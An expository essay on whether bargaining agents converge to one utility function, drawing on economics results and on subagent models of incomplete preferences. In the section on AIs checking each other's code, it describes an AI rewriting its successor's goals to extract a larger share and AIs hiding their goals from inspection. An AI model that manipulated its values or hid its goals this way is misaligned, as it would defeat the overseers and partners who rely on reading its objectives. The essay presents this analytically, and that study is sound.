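Some agreements between people with different beliefs are reasonable. A farmer and an insurer may disagree about the chance of a flood and still both have good reason to sign a policy, because the farmer wants to avoid risk. In 2014 Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson suggested testing such agreements by asking whether some single probability would make everyone expect to gain. The insurance can pass this test, but John and David's bet cannot, because at any shared probability one man's expected gain is the other's expected loss. Alice and Bob's cake also fails, because both could expect more than 20 only if the chance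 of red were above two thirds and also below one third.

This reply is convincing for a judge or a government deciding on behalf of other people. But the argument for convergence is about what bargainers will do, and bargainers act on the beliefs they have. If John and David can bet, no principle about spurious agreement will stop them. Both would choose a machine that settled their bets over one that refused to. The weaker unanimity condition therefore shows how a group could have one probability and one utility function, but gives its members no reason to adopt them.

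### Averaging two degrees of patience

Differences in patience have a similar effect, even if nobody is mistaken. A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies the value of a benefit for each period of delay. Suppose John's weekly discount factor is 0.5 and David's is 0.9. They weight their utilities equally and are choosing between shared treats, each of which gives both men the same utility when they get it.

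A treat worth 10 now is worth 10 to both John and David. A treat worth 12 next week is worth 6 to John and 10.8 to David, which averages 8.4, so together they take the 10 now. But when the choice is between 10 in week 10 and 12 in week 11, the averages are 1.75 and 1.89, so together they prefer to wait. Neither man's own preference changes, since John would always rather have the 10 a week earlier and David would always rather wait for the 12.

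The pair's preference changes because John discounts the future more steeply than David does. John's utility in week t is weighted by 0.5ᵗ and David's by 0.9ᵗ, so John's opinion about the distant future has almost no effect on the average.

| Week of the earlier treat | David's share of the weight | The pair's discount factor for the next week | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | 50% | 0.70 | 10 |
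| 1 | 64% | 0.76 | 10 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.81 | 10 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.84 | 12 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.90 | 12 |

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that when people with the same utility function but different discount factors maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, the group is always present-biased, meaning that it is more impatient about choices close at hand than about the same choices further off. If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have used to describe impulsive individuals, even though every member of this population discounts at a constant rate.

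Such differences are probably common in couples. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate by Martin Browning, based on Canadian data about life expectancy and age at marriage, that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 per cent longer than his. She therefore has good reason to care more than he does about their savings.

### A theorem about time

The pair could avoid the reversal by agreeing to use 0.7, the average of their discount factors, for every week, but they would then refuse some changes that both of them want. Suppose someone offers them a change that adds 4.7 units of utility this week, takes away 14 next week and adds 10 the week after. It is worth 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2 to John and 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2 to David, but at a discount factor of 0.7 it is worth 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2. John likes the change because it brings some utility forward, and David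 likes it because it puts some off. At an intermediate discount factor, neither advantage is large enough to make up for the loss next week.

Jackson and Yariv use changes of this kind to prove a general theorem. They consider people who share a stream of consumption and discount it at constant but different rates. They call a group's utility function for streams time-consistent if it meets two conditions. The group's ranking of two streams must stay the same when both are delayed by one period and the same consumption is added in front. The ranking also must not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a continuous function meeting such conditions must discount at a constant rate. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the function is also smooth and respects unanimity, its discount factor must be that of one of the members. If no two members have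 the same discount factor, the group must rank all streams as that member does.

Only differences in patience cause the time inconsistency. People with the same discount factor but different tastes can average their utilities and remain time-consistent. The result also requires more than two periods, because with two the group has no middle period from which to take consumption.

The theorem closely resembles the impossibility results about beliefs, and Jackson and Yariv point out the connection with Mongin's work. A future period corresponds to a possible state of the weather, and a discount factor to a probability. In both cases, the group can respect its members' shared preferences while using a single set of probabilities or discount factors only if that set belongs to one member.

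Voting doesn't help either. The member with middling patience doesn't settle every majority vote, and the majority's preferences can be inconsistent. In an example from the same paper, three people with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 compare a level stream with two alternatives, whose first three periods differ from it by (+1, −6, +6) and (+2, −6, +3). The least and most patient members prefer the first alternative to the level stream. The least patient and middle members prefer the second alternative to the first. The middle and most patient members prefer the level stream to the second, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

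A pair can violate Jackson and Yariv's first condition and still never change its mind. Suppose John and David plan to take 12 in week 11 instead of 10 in week 10, and the plan fixes the weights that led to that choice. When week 10 arrives, David's utility counts 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as much as John's, so they still wait under the plan. They would reverse the decision only if they chose again with equal weights. Jackson and Yariv conclude that such groups will go back on their decisions unless they have some way to commit themselves.

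So the theorem still allows efficient plans. It rules out a group that both shares influence among members of different patience and evaluates the future the same way every time it decides. Under an efficient plan, John gives up influence over weeks he hardly cares about in return for more of what he wants now, which is a reasonable trade for both men.

### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people combine the interests of others who differ in patience. About three quarters of the participants showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

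The 2011 working paper describes the experiment, in which 60 people at a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each round, the computer paired participants at random and paid each of them as one member of the group, according to the partner's choice, so people's decisions affected someone else's earnings but never their own. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

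Jackson and Yariv wanted to control each member's patience exactly, so they represented periods by tokens of different colours instead of making anyone wait for money. A blue token, for the first period, was worth one cent to everyone. A red token, for the second, was worth one cent multiplied by the member's discount factor, and a grey token was worth one cent multiplied by the square of that factor. To prevent arithmetic errors, they showed most participants the resulting payoffs instead of the tokens. Participants who saw the tokens made choices that were statistically indistinguishable from those of the others.

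In one pair of decisions, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had one of 0.9, and the third got 80 in every case. The planners chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, and then between the same amounts one period later.

| Decision | Earlier tokens: payoffs (total) | Later tokens: payoffs (total) |
|---|---|---|
| 105 in period 1 or 160 in period 2 | 105, 105, 80 (290) | 32, 144, 80 (256) |
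| 105 in period 2 or 160 in period 3 | 21, 95, 80 (196) | 6, 130, 80 (216) |

A planner who adds up the payoffs chooses the earlier tokens in the first decision and the later ones in the second. More than a third of the participants did this. Across all decisions of this type, 75 per cent of participants leaned only towards present bias, and one was consistent throughout. The rest either leaned the other way or did both. Just under a third of all participants chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to how evenly payoffs were spread.

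The experiment is good evidence that people who have to balance others' interests tend to add them up, with some allowance for equality. It is weaker evidence about impatience, because most planners saw only lists of payoffs and could not know that one list was a delayed version of another. Their choices showed present bias because they followed the payoff totals, which already had that bias built in. The planners also had no stake in their choices and nobody to bargain with. A couple deciding about their savings might behave differently, particularly if they can remember what they planned.

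### How the weights move

Beliefs and patience both multiply the weight that an efficient plan gives to a member's utility, so we can combine them. Suppose John and David plan their shared future at the start. After t weeks and a history h of events, the weight on member i's utility is wᵢ × δᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(h), where wᵢ is his original weight, δᵢ is his weekly discount factor, and Pᵢ(h) is the probability he gave to that history at the start.

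If John's discount factor is 0.5 and David's is 0.9, and John still puts the chance of rain each week at 0.8 and David at 0.2, then each wet week multiplies John's weight relative to David's by (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.2), or about 2.2. Each dry week multiplies David's weight relative to John's by 7.2. The ratio of their weights stays constant only if, in both wet and dry weeks, each man's discount factor times the probability he gave to that weather is the same. In general, this requires them to have the same beliefs and the same discount factor.

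Premise 5 is therefore necessary for a fixed utility function but not for a fixed plan. Wentworth and Lorell were right that a contract between subagents may have to specify a policy, and the formula describes such a policy. An observer could predict everything the pair did from the original weights, the discount factors and the forecasts, but not from a single weighted sum fitted to the first few weeks of their behavior.

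After four dry weeks, the plan would give David's wishes nearly 2,700 times as much weight as John's. Both men agreed to this possibility, which John thought unlikely at the time, but he would then have almost nothing to lose by trying to reopen the agreement.

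## Hidden preferences and agreements that can be broken

Premise 6 can fail because John is tempted to reopen the agreement. It can also fail because he or David may gain by misreporting his tastes while negotiating the agreement.

Suppose only pepperoni and anchovy are left, and John and David let a machine add up the utilities they report and order the topping with the higher total. If both report honestly, pepperoni gets 5 and anchovy gets 4. If David claims pepperoni is worth 0 to him, its total falls to 3 and he gets anchovy, which he prefers. If John then claims anchovy is worth 0 to him, both toppings total 3, and the machine can't use the totals to choose between them.

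### A buyer and a seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that, for a very common kind of bargain, any procedure that removes the incentive to lie wastes some of the gains.

In the standard case, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what it is worth to them, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever the buyer valued the object more, they would trade half the time, with an average gain of 1/3 per trade, so the expected gain per meeting would be 1/6.

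Myerson and Satterthwaite ask whether any form of bargaining can achieve this if both parties take part voluntarily and nobody outside subsidizes them. The revelation principle lets them cover every form at once. Any bargaining game can be replaced by a mediator who asks both parties for their true values and then plays the game for them exactly as they would have played it. The outcome is the same, and neither party gains by lying to the mediator, because if a lie helped, that party could have played the original game better. Any limit that holds for procedures in which neither party gains by lying therefore holds for all forms of bargaining.

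The limit arises because buyers and sellers must gain enough to reveal their values honestly. If trade is always efficient, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v. Another buyer, who values the object at 0.01 more, could imitate the first. She would pay the same, get the object equally often, and end up 0.01 × v better off than he is. To keep her honest, the procedure must give her at least that much more than him. Adding up these differences from a value of zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also expect to gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they must gain at least 1/3 per meeting on average, but trade produces only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the difference.

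Without a subsidy, the best procedure lets the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by d with probability density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

| Procedure | Share of meetings with a trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the buyer values the object more | 50% | 0.167 |
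| Best procedure without a subsidy | 28% | 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2, which either party may refuse | 25% | 0.125 |

A simple game studied by the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves the 9/64. Both parties write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.3 therefore asks for 0.45. She trades with a buyer whose value is 0.6, because he offers about 0.48. If the buyer's value is 0.5, he offers about 0.42, so she keeps the object even though he values it 0.2 more than she does.

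### The effect on premise 1

Failing to trade is not Pareto-optimal here, since any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have made both parties better off. This is worse for the convergence argument than the small delays considered earlier, which reduced every gain by a few per cent. Here the average loss is about 16 per cent, and it arises because 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades never happen.

A weaker form of premise 1 still holds. Because the parties can draw lots between honest procedures, the expected gains these procedures can produce form a convex set. Suppose the parties choose an honest procedure before learning their own values, and no other honest procedure would be better for both. Then their choice maximizes a weighted sum of their expected gains among the honest procedures.

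But they trade more like an agent that pays a fee of 1/4 for each trade than like one that maximizes a weighted sum of their true utilities. The size of this fee depends on what the parties might have wanted. If both values could have been anywhere from 0 to 2, the buyer's value would have to exceed the seller's by at least 1/2. A seller with a value of 0.5 and a buyer with a value of 0.9 would then fail to trade, although they do trade when the range is 0 to 1. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so no function of those preferences alone predicts whether they trade.

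The theorem applies whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range has some probability density. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that trade can be efficient when the second condition fails. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4, and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile trade and no others. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of results showing that trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so the theorem is a bigger problem for couples and small partnerships than for large markets. Even with only two parties, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, they need not lose more than half the possible gains to private information.

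Trading several assets at once does not always solve the problem of hidden preferences. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, considers two owners who each hold a different asset and might want the other's. The gains from trade can cover the payments needed to make both owners report their preferences honestly only when the assets are complements, meaning they are worth more together than apart.

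### Rules instead of a merged utility function

One response is that a coalition whose members cannot verify each other's honesty should adopt a decision procedure in which each member does best by following it sincerely, rather than try to build a weighted-sum maximizer. Maximizing a weighted sum requires information about everyone's utilities, and in general the only way to get it is to ask them.

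In the familiar example of cutting a cake, Alice cuts it into two pieces and Bob chooses one. If Alice values the pieces equally, she is sure of half the cake's value to her, and Bob is sure of at least half its value to him. Neither has to believe anything the other says. Members of a coalition could also put each person in charge of one type of decision, draw lots to choose who decides, or vote.

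Unlike a detailed contract, these procedures still work when an unforeseen problem comes up. They also leave each member with some power, which avoids the risk of letting one spouse decide everything.

This again reduces efficiency. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, and Alice cares only about the chocolate and Bob only about the vanilla. If Alice doesn't know Bob's taste, the safe choice is to put half the chocolate in each piece. She then gets half of what she wants, although separating the flavors would have given them both everything they wanted. If she does know his taste, she can exploit it. For example, if Bob insists on having the cherry, she can put it on a thin slice and keep the rest.

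Voting by lot has a similar weakness. Each person votes for one option and a randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, so nobody gains by naming anything but their favourite. Suppose a couple can live in the city, with utilities of (10, 0), in the country, with (0, 10), or in a small town, with (8, 8). If both vote honestly, they never get the town, and each has an expected utility of 5. They could agree to vote for the town, but then they are bargaining again, and each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

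Defenders of this approach accept that some bargaining remains, but suggest that the parties should bargain over which procedure to adopt, perhaps using Nash's solution, rather than over each outcome. Bargaining would then produce a set of rules, which need not have beliefs or goals. One conjecture is that a sufficiently elaborate procedure would have something like both. Prices in a prediction market would serve as the group's beliefs, auctions would decide who carries out a plan, and votes judging the results would serve as the group's goals. Nobody has proved that rational parties would choose such a procedure, and even if they did, its goals would not have to be a fixed weighted sum.

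### Checking each other's code

Software agents may be able to avoid the problem, because others can inspect a program. If one AI doubts that another runs the program it claims to run, the two can jointly supervise the construction of a new machine that runs this program. The AI that made the claim can then transfer all its resources to the new machine and shut down. If the program contains an explicit utility function, the doubting AI can read it. Both AIs could replace themselves in this way, or they could build a merged successor together.

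Proving one's values to the other side removes the private information that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on. It may also be hard to refuse. If buyers could easily prove their values, those with the lowest values would do so to get a lower price. Sellers would then assume that the remaining buyers had higher values, so the buyers with the next-lowest values would want to prove theirs too. Eventually, sellers would learn almost as much from a buyer who stayed silent as from one who offered proof.

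Sceptics object that the program may be a neural network, whose preferences can't be read from its code, and that an AI could change its own goals before the inspection. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource and both value it in proportion to the amount, so Nash's rule gives them half each. One of them then builds a successor that values any share below 70 per cent at −1, worse than no deal, which it values at 0. It values shares of 70 per cent or more as before. The inspection confirms that these are the successor's real preferences, and Nash's rule now gives it 70 per cent, which is also better by the original AI's standard. If both AIs do this, no division satisfies both successors and there is no deal.

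The parties could agree to count only the goals each AI had originally, which they might reconstruct from records of its training and early behaviour. Whether this would work is disputed. An AI that is good at inferring goals may face another that is equally good at hiding them, and a record of changed behaviour doesn't show whether an AI changed its goals or only how it hides them. But two AIs that both lose from suspicion have a reason to become easier to inspect, provided each can make its openness conditional on the other's. Verified mergers therefore seem most plausible for agents with simple, readable goals that they had no opportunity to rewrite.

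### When someone would rather leave

Even parties who know everything about each other may not keep an agreement. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) studies two people who can insure each other against bad luck but can stop at any time.

Suppose Alice and Bob are farmers, and each week a fair coin toss decides which of them harvests one unit of food. The other harvests nothing, and the food doesn't keep. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the amount they eat, and they count each week's utility half as much as the previous week's. If their utilities get equal weight, they should split every harvest evenly, which gives each a utility of 0.71 a week and a discounted total of 1.41.

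When Alice has the harvest, however, she can eat all of it and end the agreement. She gets 1 this week, and the chance of future harvests is worth another 0.5 to her, so she leaves for a total of 1.5. Bob would do the same in her position. The agreement therefore has to offer more to whoever has the harvest. If that person keeps 0.64 and gives away 0.36, staying is worth 0.8 this week and 0.7 for the future, which is just enough to match the 1.5 from leaving.

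A split of 0.64 to 0.36 maximizes a weighted sum of the farmers' utilities with weights of 4 to 3. The larger weight is Alice's when she has the harvest and Bob's when he has it. The farmers lose little from this change in weights, since each has an average utility of 0.70 a week, compared with 0.71 under full sharing and 0.5 alone. But an observer who expected fixed weights would be wrong about how they divide the food.

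*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) gives the general rule for efficient agreements of this kind and tests the model on data from Indian villages. In each situation there is a range of weights at which neither party would leave. If last period's weights are within the range, the parties keep them. If not, the weights move to the nearest end of the range, which gives the party who was about to leave just enough to stay. The new weights then last until either party would again rather leave.

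The shares can stop changing if both people are patient enough. Suppose Alice and Bob value each week's utility 0.6 times as much as the previous week's, and their original bargain gives Alice 60 per cent of every harvest. They keep to this split until the first week in which Bob has the harvest. Leaving is then worth 1.75 to him and staying with 40 per cent is worth only 1.58, so his share has to rise to 49 per cent to keep him from leaving. After that, neither ever has a reason to leave, so the division stays at 51 per cent for Alice and 49 per cent for Bob.

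*Implications of efficient risk sharing without commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that this pattern holds generally in its model. An efficient agreement ends in full sharing if the parties are patient enough, and otherwise it never does. In the impatient case, a social punishment that lowered a defector's utility by about 0.09 units would be enough to sustain the even split. Ligon and colleagues prove that large enough penalties can sustain any fixed weights.

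So premise 3 can hold in the long run even if nobody can enforce the agreement. But the final weights may differ from the ones the parties bargained for. In the patient case, any opening bargain that gave Alice more than 51 per cent would end at 51, because Bob's option of leaving determines the limit.

The same reasoning limits plans in which weights follow forecasts. If John could leave and look after himself, the plan would have to stop lowering his weight when he was about to leave. He and David would then have to make smaller bets than both wanted at the start.

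### Different standards of fairness

Parties that know each other's utilities and would keep their word can still fail to agree if they have different ideas of what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) studies this problem in AI systems that different developers train separately.

Suppose two agents each choose a concert and get zero utility if they choose different ones. If both choose Bach, their utilities are (4, 1), and if both choose Stravinsky, they are (2, 2). Adding the utilities favours Bach, by 5 to 4. Prioritising the worse-off agent favours Stravinsky. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the utilities, favours a fair coin toss between the two concerts, which gives expected utilities of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5. All three choices are Pareto-optimal, and each follows from a respectable principle. But if one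 agent maximises the sum and the other prioritises the worse-off agent, they go to different concerts and both get zero.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of learning agents in four simple games and then matched agents that had not trained together. Two of the games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, have only one obvious way to cooperate, and the agents usually cooperated. In the other two, cooperation can take several forms that favour different players. Agents did slightly worse there when both had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook the other's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

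The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable standards. An agent that noticed its partner following a different standard picked again from its own set instead of punishing the partner. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two sets had no standard in common.

The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts two standards will end up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn if it expects the other agent to be flexible, and if both do so, the agents fail to cooperate. The choice of standards is itself a bargaining problem. The games were small and every agent had full information about the other's rewards, so they cannot show how often such failures would happen elsewhere. They do show that premise 1 can fail even when the parties have no secrets and all follow a reasonable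 principle.

### Handing authority to one member

A group can also reach a single objective without averaging its members' wishes. Anesi and Buisseret (2023), in *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, model a group that negotiates repeatedly with an outsider and can change its own decision rule before each round. Under their assumptions, the group almost surely ends up as a dictatorship.

Suppose the group wants a concession from an outsider, who would lose either 1 or 2 by granting it. The two are equally likely, and only the outsider knows which is true. In a single round, an offer of 2 always succeeds and an offer of 1 succeeds half the time. A member who values the concession at 4 prefers to offer 2, which gains her 2 rather than an average of 1.5, but a member who values it at 2.5 prefers to risk offering 1, which gains him an average of 0.75 rather than a certain 0.5.

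Future rounds make every member more willing to gamble on a low offer. The outsider's response to that offer reveals information about the cost, and once the members know the cost, they all want to offer exactly that. A member who may be outvoted later therefore benefits from removing the disagreement now, though a member who was sure of controlling all future offers would have less need to do so.

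Suppose a group of five decides by majority. Two members badly want an agreement today and two want to gamble. The fifth would make the generous offer if she controlled all future decisions, but otherwise she prefers to gamble too, so the gamblers have a majority. The two eager members can change the result by offering her permanent control. She accepts, the three outvote the others, and the group makes the generous offer. The members sometimes pass power to a pair first, but a later round can leave only one of them in power. The process cannot reverse, because any change of rule must be made under the existing rule and a dictator has no reason to give up power.

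The group then has a single objective, but it is the dictator's. She doesn't have to be the wisest or most typical member, only the one whose vote was for sale at the right moment. An observer who inferred weights from the group's later offers would find that one member had all the weight, and could easily mistake this for the result of a bargain over whose preferences count.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The members must care much more about the present than the future, their interests must keep changing, and the outsider's cost must change from time to time so that there is always something new to disagree about. Control must also last, because authority over a single round would not change the fifth member's vote. Nobody in the model can leave the group. If the other four could leave and negotiate for themselves, the dictator would have to give their wishes enough weight to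 keep them, just as Alice had to raise Bob's share of the harvest.

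## Contracts that fill the gaps in incomplete preferences

Unlike the bargainers discussed so far, a single agent with incomplete preferences can't rank every option, so her preferences may not fit any utility function. One line of argument treats her as a small group whose members can reach a complete ranking by bargaining.

### A set of utility functions that must agree

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved that a set of utility functions can describe an agent with incomplete preferences, if her preferences between lotteries satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with continuity in a suitable form. She likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the first lottery has higher expected utility under one function and the second has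 higher expected utility under another, her preferences do not rank the two lotteries.

John and David each have a veto, and as a pair they fit this description, with one utility function for each man. With John's utility first, mushroom is worth (2, 1), pepperoni (3, 2), anchovy (1, 3), and a fair coin toss between sausage and cheese (2, 2). The pair ranks the toss above mushroom and below pepperoni, but does not rank it against anchovy.

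A gap in preferences, unlike a tie, can remain after one option improves slightly. Suppose the shop adds a free drink to the anchovy pizza, and the drink is worth 0.1 to each man. The pair prefers anchovy with the drink to anchovy without it, but still ranks neither against pepperoni. If the pair had considered anchovy and pepperoni equally good, the drink would have made them prefer anchovy.

Different sets of functions can describe the same preferences. Adding a third function equal to the sum of the two men's utilities doesn't change the preferences described, because any lottery at least as good for both men also has at least as high a sum. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from redundancies of this kind and the scales of the functions.

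The reasoning behind Harsanyi's theorem applies here too, with the agent's utility functions in place of the members of a group. If she fills all the gaps in her preferences between lotteries, keeps her existing preferences and still satisfies the expected-utility axioms, she must maximize a weighted sum of her utility functions, so filling the gaps means choosing the weights.

### A committee with vetoes

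The theorem doesn't specify what the agent does when she has to choose between options she doesn't rank. Wentworth proposed in 2019 that she keeps whatever she has. Each utility function then belongs to a subagent with a veto, and the agent makes a change only if no subagent objects. He argued that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of options. Two subagents are enough to represent the preferences over the five pizzas.

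The committee's final outcome depends on where it starts, just as John and David keep whichever topping they already have, pepperoni or anchovy. Wentworth thought many real systems depend on their history in this way, and took this as a reason to model people and markets as committees instead of single maximizers.

### Trading vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell withdraw this conclusion, crediting the counterargument to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. The earlier model let subagents trade goods but not sign contracts about how they would use their vetoes.

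In the new model, the pair holds one pizza and gets a few offers to swap it for one with a random topping. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could both gain if each gave up his veto. They sign a contract to do so before any offers arrive. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

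Suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2, and gets a single offer, equally likely to be any of the five pizzas.

| Final pizza | Probability with vetoes | Probability with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pepperoni | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Anchovy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sausage | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The contract allows two extra changes, each with probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.1. Anchovy gains 0.1 from mushroom and loses 0.1 to pepperoni, so a net 0.1 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man values pepperoni 1 more than mushroom, so each gains 0.1. John's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and David's from 2.5 to 2.6.

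### When the contract needs a coin toss

This balance depends on the offers. Suppose the shop offers pepperoni twice as often as anchovy, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and offers cheese more often to make up the difference. Under the contract, the pair now moves from mushroom to anchovy with probability 0.05 and from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 0.1. John gains 0.15 but David gains nothing, and David would lose if the shop offered pepperoni any more often.

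Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. When the men sign it, a fair coin toss decides whether David has to give up his veto. Both changes then have a probability of 0.05, so anchovy is as likely as it was without a contract, and each man gains 0.05. The same method works for other offers. Anchovy becomes steadily more likely as John's chance of losing his veto rises, and steadily less likely as David's rises, so some pair of chances always keeps the probability of anchovy unchanged.

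With three offers, as in the original example, the plain contract benefits John much more than David, even if all five pizzas are equally common. The pair soon leaves mushroom, and after that the contract mostly moves them from anchovy to pepperoni, a switch only John wants. John gains 0.22 and David gains 0.004. If David instead gives up his veto with a probability of about 0.61, each gains about 0.076.

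Leaving anchovy's probability unchanged guarantees that both men gain, whatever numbers represent their preferences, but they could also agree on other contracts. In the case with one offer and scarce anchovy, neither man loses as long as David's chance of giving up his veto is between 1/4 and 1. Nash's rule would pick 5/8, for a gain of 0.075 for John and 0.0375 for David. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the parties face a bargaining problem and that a breakdown could leave them with a worse result. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem gives one reason to expect breakdowns when preferences are private.

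### From the contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the example by calling preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy form such a trio. Whenever such a trio exists, a randomized contract can move probability from A to B and leave C as likely as before, so the system can do better by its own standards.

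If no such trio exists, the preferences fit a utility function. To construct it, we put each option in its own group, then keep merging pairs of groups that have no preferences between their members until there is at least one preference between any two remaining groups.

Suppose s and s′ are in one group and t is in another, and the system prefers s to t but has no preference between s and s′. It must have a preference between s′ and t, because otherwise the three options would form a strongly incomplete trio. If it preferred t to s′, it would also prefer s to s′, but we assumed it has no preference between them. It therefore prefers s′ to t. Repeating this step shows that it prefers every option in s's group to every option in t's group. We can then number the groups from worst to best and use each group's number as the utility of its options.

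The groups matter when the coin toss lets David keep his veto. The pair then prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between the two, so anchovy and pepperoni share a group. The utilities are 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom, 2 for both anchovy and pepperoni, and 3 for sausage.

The last step of the argument is that a system becomes stable, and stops signing contracts, only when it has a utility function. A system with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to sign another contract, and a system without them already has a utility function.

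The pair may take longer to stop making contracts when the menu is larger. If the shop also sells anchovy with the free drink, and David has kept his veto, the pair prefers this option to plain anchovy but ranks neither against pepperoni. Its preferences are strongly incomplete again, so it needs another contract.

The function also ranks only the pizzas, not lotteries between them. The contract's complete ranking fits any weights for John and David as long as each is less than twice the other. If John's weight is larger, the pair should prefer a fair toss between sausage and cheese to anchovy, and if David's is larger, it should prefer anchovy. The contract doesn't determine whose weight is larger, so it gives the pair a utility function that orders its options but doesn't make it an expected-utility maximizer.

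Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as informal and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. They point out that the men might accept a pizza they dislike to trade it for a better one later. The contract would then have to value each pizza partly by what it could bring in later trades, and that value changes as time runs out or as the men learn which offers are common. Oddly, the men in the model plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future whenever they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could describe a system whose preferences a designer or evolution has shaped in advance.

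### Whether the veto rule is to blame

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to shut down, argues that the pair loses out because its veto rule ignores later trades. Suppose the pair holds mushroom and knows that the shop will swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni, but won't swap mushroom for pepperoni directly. John vetoes the trade for anchovy, so the pair is stuck with mushroom.

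Thornley proposes a rule he calls Caprice, after a similar rule that Brian Weatherson devised for agents with several probability functions. An agent that follows it rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. Both men prefer ending with pepperoni to keeping mushroom, so the pair must accept anchovy. The pair may then keep the anchovy or exchange it for pepperoni, and avoids the loss in either case without a contract and without ranking anchovy against the other toppings.

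Wentworth objected that agents usually do not know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that they can apply the rule to lotteries. Suppose John and David will be offered pepperoni for anchovy with probability p. Accepting anchovy and then trading it for pepperoni if possible is worth 1 + 2p to John and 3 − p to David, while keeping mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David. If p is at least 1/2, accepting is no worse for John and better for David, so the pair must accept. If p is lower, John expects to do worse by accepting, and the rule allows either choice.

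Caprice also handles the random offers in the contract example if the pair chooses its whole policy in advance. With one offer and equally common pizzas, refusing both disputed changes gives expected utilities of (2.1, 2.5). The rule excludes this policy because accepting both gives (2.2, 2.6). But the pair could also accept only the change to anchovy, for (2.0, 2.7), or only the change to pepperoni, for (2.3, 2.4).

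An agent that can't foresee later offers may still miss out, but it won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Only someone who can foresee more than the agent, such as its designer, would have a reason to fill the gaps, and even a designer would need to know which offers are common. Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B, which it does not rank. Half the time, choosing B would let it trade for an improved version of A, and the other half, choosing A would let it trade for an improved version of B. If the designer makes it always choose A, half the time it will end up with A when it could have had the improved version of A. Always choosing B, or picking at random, would also miss an improvement half the time.

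### A money pump against gaps

Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences are themselves irrational. In a money pump for the pizza pair, the pair starts with pepperoni, and a trader offers anchovy in exchange. The pair doesn't rank the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers mushroom for the anchovy, and the pair may accept again. If it does, it ends up with mushroom, which both men like less than pepperoni.

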